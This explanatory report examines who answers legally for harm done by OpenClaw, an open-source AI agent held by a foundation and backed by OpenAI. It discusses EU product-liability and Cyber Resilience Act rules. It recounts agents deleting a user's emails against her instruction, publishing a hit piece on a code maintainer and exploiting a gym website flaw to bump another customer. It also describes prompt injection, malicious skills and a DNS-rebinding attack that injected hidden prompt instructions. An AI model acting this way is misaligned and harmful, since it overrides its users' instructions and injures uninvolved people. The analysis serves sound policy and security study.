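# Who is accountable when an AI lab sponsors an open-source agent held by a foundation: OpenAI and OpenClaw

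## How OpenAI came to support OpenClaw, and what accountability means here

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that runs on a person's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and carries them out using that person's files, accounts and software. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. He joined OpenAI in February 2026, and in July a US nonprofit, the OpenClaw Foundation, launched to hold the project. OpenAI gives the foundation money, employs Steinberger and sells language models on which the agent can run, but it does not own the project.

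When a copy of OpenClaw deletes somebody's files or leaks a client's records, several parties are connected to the harm, and it isn't obvious which of them should answer for it. In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic, a rival AI company, regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. No court appears to have ruled on an arrangement like the one between OpenAI and the OpenClaw Foundation.

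### One task, from chat message to action

SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) likens OpenClaw to a digital secretary, in contrast with a browser-based chatbot that only answers questions. Suppose a user who is away from home sends a WhatsApp message asking OpenClaw, running on their home computer, to archive this month's newsletters in their inbox.

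OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* describes what happens next. The gateway, the part of the program that manages the chat connections, receives the message and matches it to an existing conversation. OpenClaw then assembles a prompt, the full text the language model will read, from standing instructions, descriptions of the installed add-ons, some background files, the earlier conversation and the new message. It sends the prompt to the model, which may run on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

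The model can only return text, so it cannot access the inbox directly. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, such as a command that searches the mailbox for newsletters. OpenClaw runs the command on the user's computer and sends the result back to the model, which returns the next request. This repeats until the model returns an ordinary reply, which OpenClaw posts to WhatsApp and saves with the rest of the conversation. By default, a single run can last up to 48 hours.

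OpenClaw runs an agent's commands on the host machine without asking for approval unless the user changes the settings, according to its *Security trust model*. The developers describe this as a deliberate choice for a program that serves one trusted person. Sandboxing, which confines an agent's commands to a sealed-off environment, is also off by default, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. Another reason for such defaults is that users complained about tighter restrictions. In an interview published as GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the project's maintainers, who review and accept changes to the code, described being caught between those complaints and the security incidents that looser restrictions could bring.

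Different people may have made each part of the system that archived those newsletters. The language model chose the commands, and the harness carried them out. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. OpenClaw is a harness, and the user picks the model. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek among the options. OpenAI may therefore have supplied the model in some installations but not in others.

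The add-ons are called skills. A skill teaches the agent a particular task, such as handling a certain mail service, and people often install skills written by strangers. Wang and colleagues describe a skill as containing a label that helps the agent decide when to use it, instructions in ordinary language, and supporting files that can include scripts. A skill can therefore do damage by steering the model with its wording or by running code that acts directly on the computer.

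### From weekend project to foundation

The project changed its name several times in its first ten weeks, so early reports about it are confusing. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog that has followed OpenClaw closely, traces the names through the code's history. The project began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. It became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in January. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, whose model is called Claude, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January.

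The project also went viral in January. Around the end of the month it had more than 114,000 GitHub stars, which users of the code-hosting site give to bookmark projects they like. By mid-February Willison put the figure at 196,000, with 600 people contributing code, and on 26 August GitHub showed about 388,000. Stars measure attention better than use. The OpenClaw Foundation reports 4.5 million new "claws" a week but doesn't define the term. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, cites Google search data showing that interest peaked in March and has fallen a good deal since.

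OpenClaw raised security concerns as it gained users. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) mentions a user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage. Security experts objected to a combination of features more than to any single bug: the agent can read private data, takes in material from strangers, and can send information out.

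Steinberger announced on his website on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI. He promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent", and that the foundation would aim to support more models and companies. He wrote that OpenAI already sponsored the project and had made strong commitments to let him spend time on it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed a day later with a post on X, which Gruber (2026) reproduces. Altman wrote that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents" and that OpenAI expected this to "quickly become core to our product offerings". He said a foundation would hold OpenClaw as an open-source project, which OpenAI would continue to support.

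Both Steinberger and Altman promised a foundation, open code and continued support from OpenAI, but only Steinberger used the word "independent". Altman's remark about core products most naturally refers to the new agents that Steinberger would build at OpenAI, not to OpenClaw. But the remark is a sentence away from his mention of OpenClaw, and anyone who thinks OpenAI should answer for OpenClaw will quote them together. Gruber, a technology blogger, doubted even the promise of openness, and predicted that OpenClaw would stay as open as the "open" in OpenAI's name. Neither Steinberger nor Altman said who would pay if the agent hurt someone, or whether OpenAI would test it for safety.

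The OpenClaw Foundation launched in July. Its launch statement describes it as a 501(c)(3) organisation, the US tax category for charities, whose job is to keep the code open, independent and under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell the software. The foundation hired the project's first full-time team and named ten people, six of them engineers. OpenAI was by then a major donor, and the foundation says it had committed to supporting the foundation's stewardship of OpenClaw "as open and independent". OpenAI's commitment is therefore on record, though second hand. The launch statement also says that Steinberger, who works at OpenAI, is still "making the calls". How far that is true in practice matters a great deal to the third view below.

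Version 2.0 came out on 30 August, with code from 933 contributors, by TechSpot's count, and more than 16,000 accepted changes, about half of all those in the project's history. Franzen describes it as a turn from a personal tool towards one for teams and companies, with shared sessions, role-based permissions, and optional stronger sandboxing. If companies adopt it, a mistake could affect their staff and customers as well as the enthusiast who installed it. The project has kept up its pace since, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* documents another release from October.

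### The parties

The table shows each party's role. Most of the facts about money and partnerships come from the OpenClaw launch statement, which gives no amounts.

| Party | Connection with OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Donates to the OpenClaw Foundation, employs Steinberger, supports the computing needed to run models, supplied a security tool, and hosts Claw Labs, a team under Steinberger that works on shared product improvements |
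| Peter Steinberger | Created OpenClaw and still leads it while working at OpenAI |
| OpenClaw Foundation | US nonprofit that holds the project and pays its full-time staff |
| Other donors | The University of Michigan (the largest), Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company; Red Hat became a sponsor in September |
| Integrators | Companies that build the code into their own products, such as Microsoft with Scout and NVIDIA with NemoClaw |
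| Skill authors | Anyone who writes an add-on and shares it, often through ClawHub, the project's own exchange |
| Operators | The people and organisations that install and run a copy |
| Injured outsiders | People who never chose to use OpenClaw and suffer from what someone else's copy does |

Some parties fill more than one row. Microsoft sells a product based on OpenClaw and contributes code to it. Red Hat, a maker of business software, had a maintainer working on the project before *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation* (Watt, 2026) announced its sponsorship on 9 September. An operator can also be the victim.

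The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It is separate from the OpenClaw Foundation and does not hold the OpenClaw project. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that on 16 November the state's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, alleging that unsafe tests let OpenAI's agents reach outside computer systems. A headline containing "foundation" and "OpenAI agents" may therefore have nothing to do with OpenClaw.

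### Three kinds of harm

An agent like this can hurt people in quite different ways, and the candidates for blame change with them.

Sometimes an attacker exploits a flaw in the harness. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Oasis Security that a malicious web page could take over an OpenClaw agent on the visitor's own machine, with no plug-in and no user action beyond ordinary browsing. This is a conventional software vulnerability. Someone wrote faulty code and someone can fix it, but operators remain exposed until they install the fix.

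In other cases the harness works as designed and the operator installs a malicious skill. Cisco's security researchers tested one third-party skill in January and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. The wrongdoer here is the skill's author, who may be anonymous and beyond the reach of any court. The remaining question is whether whoever ran the exchange should have caught the skill. The survey by Wang and colleagues also cites a Cisco finding that 26% of publicly available agent skills had at least one vulnerability, but vulnerabilities can come from carelessness, so that figure doesn't measure how many authors meant harm.

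The remaining kind of case is the most awkward for the law, because the agent does something harmful although nobody has attacked it and its software has no flaw. Willison has collected several examples. In February a user, Summer Yue, told her agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that OpenClaw compressed the conversation to make room and lost the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails. She typed "stop" from her phone to no effect and had to run to the computer. In the same month an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a post accusing him of prejudice. Some observers doubted that it had acted without prompting. Shambaugh could not at first find out who ran the agent, though the operator later contacted him anonymously.

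An August case involved an Australian gym. A user's agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, found a security flaw in the gym's booking site, which did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent cancelled another customer's place on the waiting list, which moved its own user from fourth to third. The customer who lost the place had no dealings with OpenClaw, Anthropic or the agent's user, and OpenAI's models were not involved.

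The borders between these kinds are debatable, and a good deal of money could depend on where they are drawn. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model obeys them as if they came from the user. According to its documentation, the OpenClaw project closes reports of attacks that rely on prompt injection alone without action, unless they also get past a permission check, a login or a sandbox. Its developers add that most failures "are not exotic exploits" but cases where someone messaged the bot and the bot did as asked. By that standard, an injected instruction that leads an agent to leak files does not reveal a flaw in OpenClaw. An injured person could fairly reply that an agent that reads strangers' text and runs commands without asking has a defective design. The same argument could be made in Yue's case, since a program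 that can lose an instruction to wait is arguably faulty, even if every line of code ran as written.

### Three senses of accountability

Accountability here involves at least three duties. The first is to pay for harm, which lawyers call liability. The second is to receive reports of security flaws, fix them and warn users. The third is to answer for safety testing, which means showing that someone checked what the system could do before its release, and facing consequences if the checks were poor. California's suit against OpenAI mostly concerns the third duty. The state asks for an injunction and penalties of $2,500 per violation over how OpenAI ran its tests, whereas a victim would ask for compensation.

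These duties can fall on different parties in a single incident. Suppose an accountant running OpenClaw with an OpenAI model visits a hostile web page. A flaw in the harness lets the page take control of the agent, which sends out a client's tax records. The client would most obviously seek compensation from the accountant, who chose the agent and gave it the files. But compensation wouldn't fix the flaw. The code's maintainers are in the best position to fix it for every user, and the documentation asks people who find flaws to report them privately to the project.

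Another question is whether anyone tested how readily the model follows hostile instructions when it has a harness and a client's files to work with. OpenAI owes an answer about the model itself, because it trained the model and sells access to it. If the accountant had picked Claude, Anthropic would owe that answer. But the combination of model and harness did the damage, and it is much less clear that anyone owes an answer about that.

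The example assigns each duty to the most obvious candidate, but each assignment is open to challenge. The accountant might say that the defaults were dangerous, and the OpenClaw Foundation might say that it gives the software away without promising that it is safe. If it turned out that OpenAI's staff had known about the flaw and delayed the repair, the client might blame OpenAI instead.

Most of the argument is among three views. The first is that whoever runs the agent, or sells products built on it, should answer for what it does, because they decide where it works and what it can access. The second is that the OpenClaw Foundation is responsible because it holds the code and can fix it, but that its responsibility should be limited to what is suitable for a charity that gives its software away. The third is that OpenAI is responsible for as much of the project as it funds and directs,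 regardless of who formally holds the code.

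## First view: those who run or sell the agent are responsible

People who hold this view start from the fact that OpenClaw is free. A company that sells kettles can include testing and insurance in the price, so all its customers share the cost of the few kettles that catch fire. Programmers who give code away can't spread the cost this way. Hundreds of people contributed code to version 2.0, and most of them will never know who runs it or for what. If an injured stranger could sue each of them, many would stop contributing, and few of those who stayed could pay a large award.

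Operators make the decisions that turn the code into a risk, such as which model to use, which skills to install, which accounts the agent can open, and who may send it messages. The same release is close to harmless on a spare laptop with an empty mailbox but dangerous on an accountant's office computer, and the developers have no say in where a copy ends up. The operator also benefits from what the agent does. In the Australian gym case, the agent moved its user up the waiting list by removing somebody else, and it seems fair to hold the user responsible for that person's loss.

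Companies that build OpenClaw into products are even better placed to take responsibility, because they can settle on one configuration, test it, charge for it and insure it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) already advises companies to check whether their insurance policies cover faulty software, lost data and psychological injury.

Open-source organisations made much the same case while the EU was rewriting its product laws. In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python programming language, objected that the drafts might make developers of free components pay for how others used them in commercial products. It wanted whoever had an agreement with the consumer to be liable. The Eclipse Foundation, the Open Source Initiative and others raised related worries that month about the Cyber Resilience Act, which belongs with the second view.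 These bodies were protecting themselves, since they were the likely defendants. But the Python Software Foundation has paid staff and corporate sponsors, so its argument never depended on developers being unpaid hobbyists. This matters for OpenClaw, which also has paid staff and corporate sponsors.

### What the licence disclaims

OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, whose one condition is that copies keep the licence notice. The authors provide the software "as is", without a warranty of any kind. A warranty is a promise about quality, and the law sometimes implies one even if nobody stated it. The authors also accept no liability for any claim, whether "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". A tort is a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract, such as carelessly injuring a passer-by.

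The warranty disclaimer mostly holds between the giver and the user. Someone who paid nothing and received a copy with a notice disclaiming any warranty will struggle to show that the developers promised it would be safe. The liability disclaimer is less likely to hold. Courts in many countries won't let people exclude liability in advance for deliberate harm or gross carelessness, and consumer law often restricts such clauses further. German law produces a similar result without any licence, because a person who makes a gift is normally liable only for intent and gross negligence. It is also debatable whether a user who installs the program without reading the licence has agreed to its terms.

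The customer who lost a place at the gym certainly hasn't. A contract binds the people who make it, and they can't sign away someone else's rights. If the developers owed that customer a duty to take care, the disclaimer does not remove it. But the customer would still have to show that the developers owed this duty and broke it, and that the breach caused the loss. Courts are also generally slow to compensate people who have lost only money or an opportunity.

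The licence doesn't protect an operator either, since it covers "authors or copyright holders" and an operator is usually neither. The accountant whose agent leaked a client's tax records can't use it as a defence against the client's claim. The disclaimer matters mainly after the accountant has paid the client and wants somebody to share the bill. It makes it hard to recover anything from the developers, so the operator bears the cost, as people who hold the first view think it should.

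### When an operator is negligent

An injured outsider who sues the operator would usually have to prove negligence. The details vary between countries, but the victim generally has to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would, and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates. The agent can't be a defendant because it isn't a legal person. In California, the operator can't argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously, a rule that matters more to the third view.

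An OpenClaw operator who gives the agent a client's files, lets strangers message it, leaves the sandbox off and ignores security updates for months would be careless by almost any standard. Professionals face a stricter test than hobbyists, because clients rely on them. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for Austrian business owners to the new EU product liability rules, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. In Januschewsky's view, using the tool doesn't make the adviser a manufacturer, but the adviser remains liable under the ordinary rules for mistakes in the letters.

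Summer Yue's case would be harder if the emails had belonged to somebody else. She took the careful step of telling the agent to wait for approval, but it lost the instruction. Under negligence law, a victim cannot recover damages from an operator who took reasonable care. Supporters of the first view could propose a stricter rule. Employers generally pay for wrongs their staff commit at work, however carefully they chose the staff, and some legal systems treat keepers of dangerous animals similarly. Until lawmakers or courts adopt such a rule for agents, the operator has to pay only if the victim can show fault.

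### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone further for companies that sell the agent. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, number 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law. Under both, the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless. Applying the new directive to OpenClaw takes several steps.

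Software now counts as a product, whether it is stored on the user's computer or runs as an online service. Article 4 lists it alongside electricity and raw materials. Developers may try to use one exclusion. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, class "the mere source code of software" as information, which is not a product. Posting readable code may therefore differ legally from supplying a program that is ready to install, and OpenClaw's developers do both.

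The next question is whether someone supplied the software commercially. Article 2(2) excludes open-source programs developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". According to the recitals, contributing code does not count as putting it on the market, and neither does placing it in a public repository unless that happens in the course of business. Supply by a nonprofit is in principle also non-commercial. But the directive covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and the recitals treat software as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it and the supplier uses that data for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. Whether the OpenClaw Foundation qualifies for the exclusion is discussed under the second view.

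Suppose that it does, and that a company then builds OpenClaw into a product and sells it. The recitals cover almost exactly this case. An injured person can claim against the company for a defect in the free component, but not against the component's makers, because they never put a product on the market. The company therefore takes on the whole risk of the free code, whereas with a bought-in component the injured person could sue both manufacturers for the full amount and leave them to divide the cost. The directive also counts as a manufacturer anyone who puts their own name or trademark on the product, or who substantially modifies it and passes it on in the course of business. Januschewsky concludes that anyone who forks an open-source project (copies it and develops the copy separately) and supplies the result to customers should expect to count as a manufacturer.

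Skills complicate this. A manufacturer is not responsible for an add-on merely because it made installation technically possible or recommended certain brands. But the recitals give the example of a smart television presented as including a video app, where the manufacturer is responsible for defects in the app even though the buyer has to download it from a third party's website. By analogy, a company that advertises an OpenClaw-based assistant as able to do the customer's bookkeeping may be liable for the bookkeeping skill, even if an unrelated developer wrote it.

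A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given how people will foreseeably use it. Three of the details are bad news for anyone selling an agent:

- Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.
- An attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes, although the victim's own carelessness can, for example in failing to install an update.

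Claimants also get help with proof. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely, though the company may contest the presumption. Article 15 bars a company from limiting by contract what it owes the injured person, so the MIT disclaimer does not protect an integrator from such a claim.

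However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), property damage and loss of data. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for work or data used even partly for work. An inbox that mixes family and office messages would probably not be covered. The accountant's client would probably have no claim either, because the recitals distinguish destroyed data from leaked data and leave leaks to privacy law. Losing a place on the gym's waiting list is also not covered. For most of the harms OpenClaw is known for, victims would get no compensation under this directive, whoever had supplied the agent.

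### When the directive applies, and where

The directive covers products that first go on sale on or after 9 December 2026. As first published, it applied only to products placed on the market after that date, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start one day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 law, and Januschewsky notes that lawyers used to dispute whether that law covered software. If an update changes what an older product does in a way that adds a new danger, the directive treats it as a new product from the day of the update. An assistant that went on sale in November and gains the ability to make payments in January could be an example.

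The directive binds governments rather than companies, so each of the 27 member states has to write it into national law. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, while Austria had closed a consultation in November but had no government bill before parliament as of 4 December.

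Delay could cost victims money, because a person generally can't rely directly on a directive in a claim against a private company. An Austrian whose assistant deletes the family photos in January may have to sue under Austria's 1988 act and ask the court to interpret it generously.

National laws will also differ a little. The tracker *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) compares the drafts. Most keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the science of the time, but Finland's does not. That defence may decide a case about an agent whose behaviour surprises even the people who trained the model.

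### NVIDIA and Microsoft as integrators

NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a good test of the claim that integrators should be accountable for their own choices. NVIDIA released it in March as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026). NemoClaw runs the agent in a sandbox and can connect it to a language model on the user's own machine so that no prompts go to an outside company.

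*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) describes how this arrangement went wrong. NemoClaw can run the local model through Ollama, a separate open-source program. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the sandboxed agent can't reach it. NVIDIA solved this by having NemoClaw's set-up configure Ollama to listen on every network connection. But Ollama has no password and relies on two checks to keep out hostile web pages, one of which it skips when it accepts connections from other computers.

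An attacker could get past the other check with a known trick, DNS rebinding. After the victim opens a page on the attacker's site, the attacker changes the site's address record so that its name points to the victim's own computer. The browser still treats whatever responds there as part of the attacker's site. One visit was enough to take control of the model server. In their demonstration, Itach and Luz altered the template that turns a conversation into text for the model, adding a hidden instruction to every prompt. OpenClaw could not detect the change, which persisted into later conversations. NemoClaw's installer described Ollama to users as being on "localhost", which suggests that it was private.

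This attack did not require a bug in OpenClaw. Ollama's default setting blocked it, and NVIDIA changed that setting, though NVIDIA might say in its defence that Ollama's designers could have required a password. The earlier Oasis Security finding, in which a web page could take over an OpenClaw agent directly, would look almost the same to a victim but involves a different party's mistake. NVIDIA also fixed its flaw, which fits the first view. Oasis researchers reported the NVIDIA flaw privately to the company's security team, and NVIDIA released a fix on 25 August, rating the severity 8.1 out of 10, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

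Itach and Luz describe a demonstration and report no victims. The directive would have come too late to help any victims, and it covers wiped personal files but not stolen ones. For future versions, NVIDIA could not rely only on the software being free. Januschewsky is unsure but thinks a free tool on a company's website is probably still commercial.

Microsoft is a clearer example of commercial supply. According to OpenClaw's blog, Microsoft Autopilot, like Scout, is based on the project, and Microsoft's contributors work on OpenClaw's Windows support and policy conformance. Suppose a Microsoft engineer contributes faulty code to OpenClaw, and it deletes the personal files of two people, one using the free version and the other using Autopilot. Under the directive, the Autopilot user can claim against Microsoft as manufacturer. The other user can't, because contributing to free software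 isn't supplying it, although ordinary negligence law might still help. Supporters of the first view would accept that result if it keeps companies willing to contribute. A critic could answer that the rule lets a company benefit from the free version's popularity while bearing the risk only for the paid one.

If Autopilot destroys a business customer's sales records, the business can't claim under the directive, because it isn't a natural person and the data were used for work. It would have to rely on its contract with Microsoft, which Microsoft probably drafted.

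### An operator nobody could find

The first view works best when the operator can be identified and can pay compensation. The matplotlib incident of February 2026 is a hard case for this view because the victim at first didn't know who the operator was or whether they could pay.

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, and Willison (2026) concluded in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it ran on OpenClaw. It had submitted a small speed improvement that the project had requested and labelled as suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh closed the submission as a matter of routine. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces part of the agent's published reply, in which it accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of having decided that AI agents weren't welcome. Shambaugh, quoted by jmason.ie (2026), called the post "an angry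 hit piece disparaging my character and attempting to damage my reputation". He worried less about people who knew the story than about strangers, or other agents, who might look up his name and find the post.

Product liability law would not have helped, because the directive does not cover harm to reputation and there was no commercial product to sue over. Shambaugh would have needed a claim such as defamation against the person running the agent. He would first have had to sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to make GitHub or a model company disclose who held the account, and few people would spend that much money over a blog post. The claim might then have failed on its merits, because US law gives wide protection to opinions, including unfair ones.

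The operator eventually got in touch anonymously. A Longterm Wiki page that appears to copy a later post by Shambaugh summarises the operator's explanation. The operator set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran in a sandbox with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh.

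The operator took real precautions, but the ones on record were for the operator's own protection. The sandbox kept the operator's private data from leaking but did not protect Shambaugh. The six days are the best evidence of fault. People can disagree about whether someone who starts an agent should foresee that it will insult a volunteer, but there is much less room for disagreement once the insult is online.

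A second wrong in the same affair shows how it helps a victim to know who is responsible, and for that party to have a reputation to lose. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotes to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Shambaugh asked for a correction and an explanation in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and the site published a statement admitting what had happened.

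Even when everyone knows who the operator is, the operator may be too poor to pay for the harm an agent could cause, and so have too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage, and its operator could remove the risk by spending $3,000 on a safer set-up. The expected harm is $10,000, so the money is well spent. But an operator whose total wealth is $100,000 can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $1,000 and taking the risk is cheaper. If the damage happens, the victim recovers at most a tenth of it.

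The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, as with cars. An insurer would charge more for an agent with no sandbox, which would give even a poor operator a reason to use one. But somebody who hides their name probably won't buy a policy. Many countries compensate victims of uninsured drivers through a fund that motor insurers pay into. Article 8(5) of the directive similarly allows states to compensate victims when no liable party exists or can pay, preferably without using public money, but it doesn't require them to and covers only damage from defective products. The obvious contributors to a fund for agents are the companies that make money from agents, but charging them would be a considerable departure from the idea that whoever runs the agent should pay.

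### Who chose the settings?

The developers' control over OpenClaw's default settings weakens the argument from control, even when the operator is rich and easy to find. Operators can change the agent's permissions, but the developers chose to start it without approval checks or a sandbox, and many people never change defaults. The developers also know more about the dangers than a new user does, and one change by them would protect everyone who installs the next version. OpenClaw's blog announces an "auto mode" that checks commands against a policy and keeps a human involved, but users have to turn it on, and those who need it most are the least likely to do so.

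Defenders of the first view can reasonably reply that the documentation describes the defaults and the user they are meant for, a single trusted person on their own machine. An accountant who gives the same set-up a client's files is using it in a way its developers did not intend. Users' complaints taught the maintainers that tighter settings have drawbacks too, and any default will be wrong for somebody. Integrators can choose different defaults for their own customers, as NVIDIA did when it put the agent in a sandbox.

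This answer is convincing for the programmers who made up much of OpenClaw's early audience, but less so for the people its developers now want to reach. The project's blog describes a mission "to bring personal AI to everyone" and promotes an installer that helps newcomers set up a working agent faster. It also profiles a man from a family pest-control business in Florida who helps other local companies start using OpenClaw. The owner of such a company is unlikely to read a page on trust boundaries before connecting the office email, and the developers can foresee that.

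If the company had bought an OpenClaw-based product from Microsoft, a dangerous default would be part of the product's design, and a court applying the directive could find the product defective despite the warnings. With the free version, the exclusion for non-commercial software may rule out that claim and leave only national negligence law. An injured customer would then have to persuade a judge that people who give software away owe a duty of care to strangers when they choose its default settings. No court appears to have decided whether they do for an agent like OpenClaw.

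## Second view: the foundation is responsible, within limits

The second view is that responsibility should fall on the people who publish the code, because they can make every new copy of OpenClaw safer, while an operator can make only one copy safer. Since July the OpenClaw Foundation, a legal body that can take on this responsibility, has held the project. It employs six engineers. According to OpenClaw's launch statement, Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has also supplied full-time maintainers and a direct line to its security team for passing on vulnerabilities. Researchers who find flaws need somewhere to report them, and companies that build on the code need someone to ask when repairs are coming. An organisation that will still exist in five years can serve both better than a programmer who may change jobs.

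The Heartbleed flaw shows what can happen when a widely used open-source project is underfunded. In April 2014, researchers revealed that the bug, in a free encryption library called OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of a large share of the world's web servers. Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, but it had one full-time developer and had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations. Suing that developer would have achieved very little, because the project needed money for people to check the code.

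Supporters of this view want limits because a project doesn't need a foundation. One programmer can publish the same code in a public repository under their own name. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance, an individual who publishes a free version of a program is outside the EU's main law on software security. If foundations faced the same duties as software companies, a project's founder would have a good reason not to set one up, and without one, users would get the same code with nobody paid to maintain it.

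This is a prediction, and mostly one that foundations make about themselves. But the EU came close to testing it.

### Stewards and manufacturers

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed security rules for nearly all software and connected devices. The draft exempted free software only outside commercial activity, and it treated charging for technical support as a sign of such activity. Foundations feared that they would count as manufacturers, which led to the protests of April 2023. Lawmakers responded by creating a separate category, the open-source software steward, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act. "In general, we are pleased with the outcome," said Mike Milinkovich, head of the Eclipse Foundation, as quoted in TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common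 standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act*. His reaction suggests that foundations can live with light duties, though it doesn't show what they would have done under heavier ones.

A steward is "a legal person, other than a manufacturer" whose purpose is to give systematic and sustained support to the development of specific free programs. The programs must be "intended for commercial activities", and the steward must ensure their viability. A manufacturer develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A manufacturer may charge nothing, but the act covers it only if it supplies the product in the course of a commercial activity.

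Article 24 requires a steward to keep a documented security policy that encourages developers to build a secure product, deal with vulnerabilities effectively and share what they learn about them. The steward must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, and show them the policy if they make a reasoned request. The act requires much more of a manufacturer.

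| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Assess and document the risks, remove known exploitable flaws, ship with secure default settings | Have a written security policy |
| Flaws found later | Repair them without delay, normally for at least five years | Encourage the developers to handle them well |
| Proof | Technical file, declaration of conformity and CE mark | The policy itself; a steward may not use the CE mark |
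| Reporting to authorities | Actively exploited flaws and severe incidents | The same, but only so far as the steward helps develop the product or its own development systems are affected |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The row on default settings would matter a great deal for OpenClaw, which starts with its sandbox off and runs commands without asking. A manufacturer would have trouble describing that as a "secure by default configuration", but a steward has no duty to provide one. Article 24 also doesn't say that a steward must repair anything itself. One reason to support the second view is that the foundation is in the best position to fix the code, but EU law does not require it to.

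A drafting mistake briefly put the exemption from fines in doubt. As first published, Article 64(10) lifted the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 but left out paragraph 2, which sets the largest. A lawyer could have argued that a steward that failed to report an exploited flaw could still be fined up to €15 million. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changed "3 to 9" to "2 to 9" in July 2025. This appears to be the only change so far to the rules on stewards.

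Authorities still have some power over a steward that ignores its duties. OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*, from a Linux Foundation project on open-source security, quotes Article 52(3), which says an authority must require the steward to correct the failure. But without a fine, the order depends heavily on the steward's willingness to comply. The duty to keep a security policy also hasn't begun, since most of the act applies from 11 December 2027.

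### Does the OpenClaw Foundation fit the definition?

The OpenClaw Foundation is almost certainly a legal person, because it is a registered US nonprofit that employs staff. Steinberger is an individual, not a legal person in this sense, so he can't be a steward however much he does for the project.

The foundation also supports OpenClaw systematically. The act's recitals count governing a project, steering its development and hosting its code as sustained support. The final guidance leaves some doubt about bodies that help a project only incidentally, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. That doubt might apply to a company whose staff fix occasional bugs, but it doesn't apply to the OpenClaw Foundation, because its launch statement gives protecting and stewarding OpenClaw as the reason it exists.

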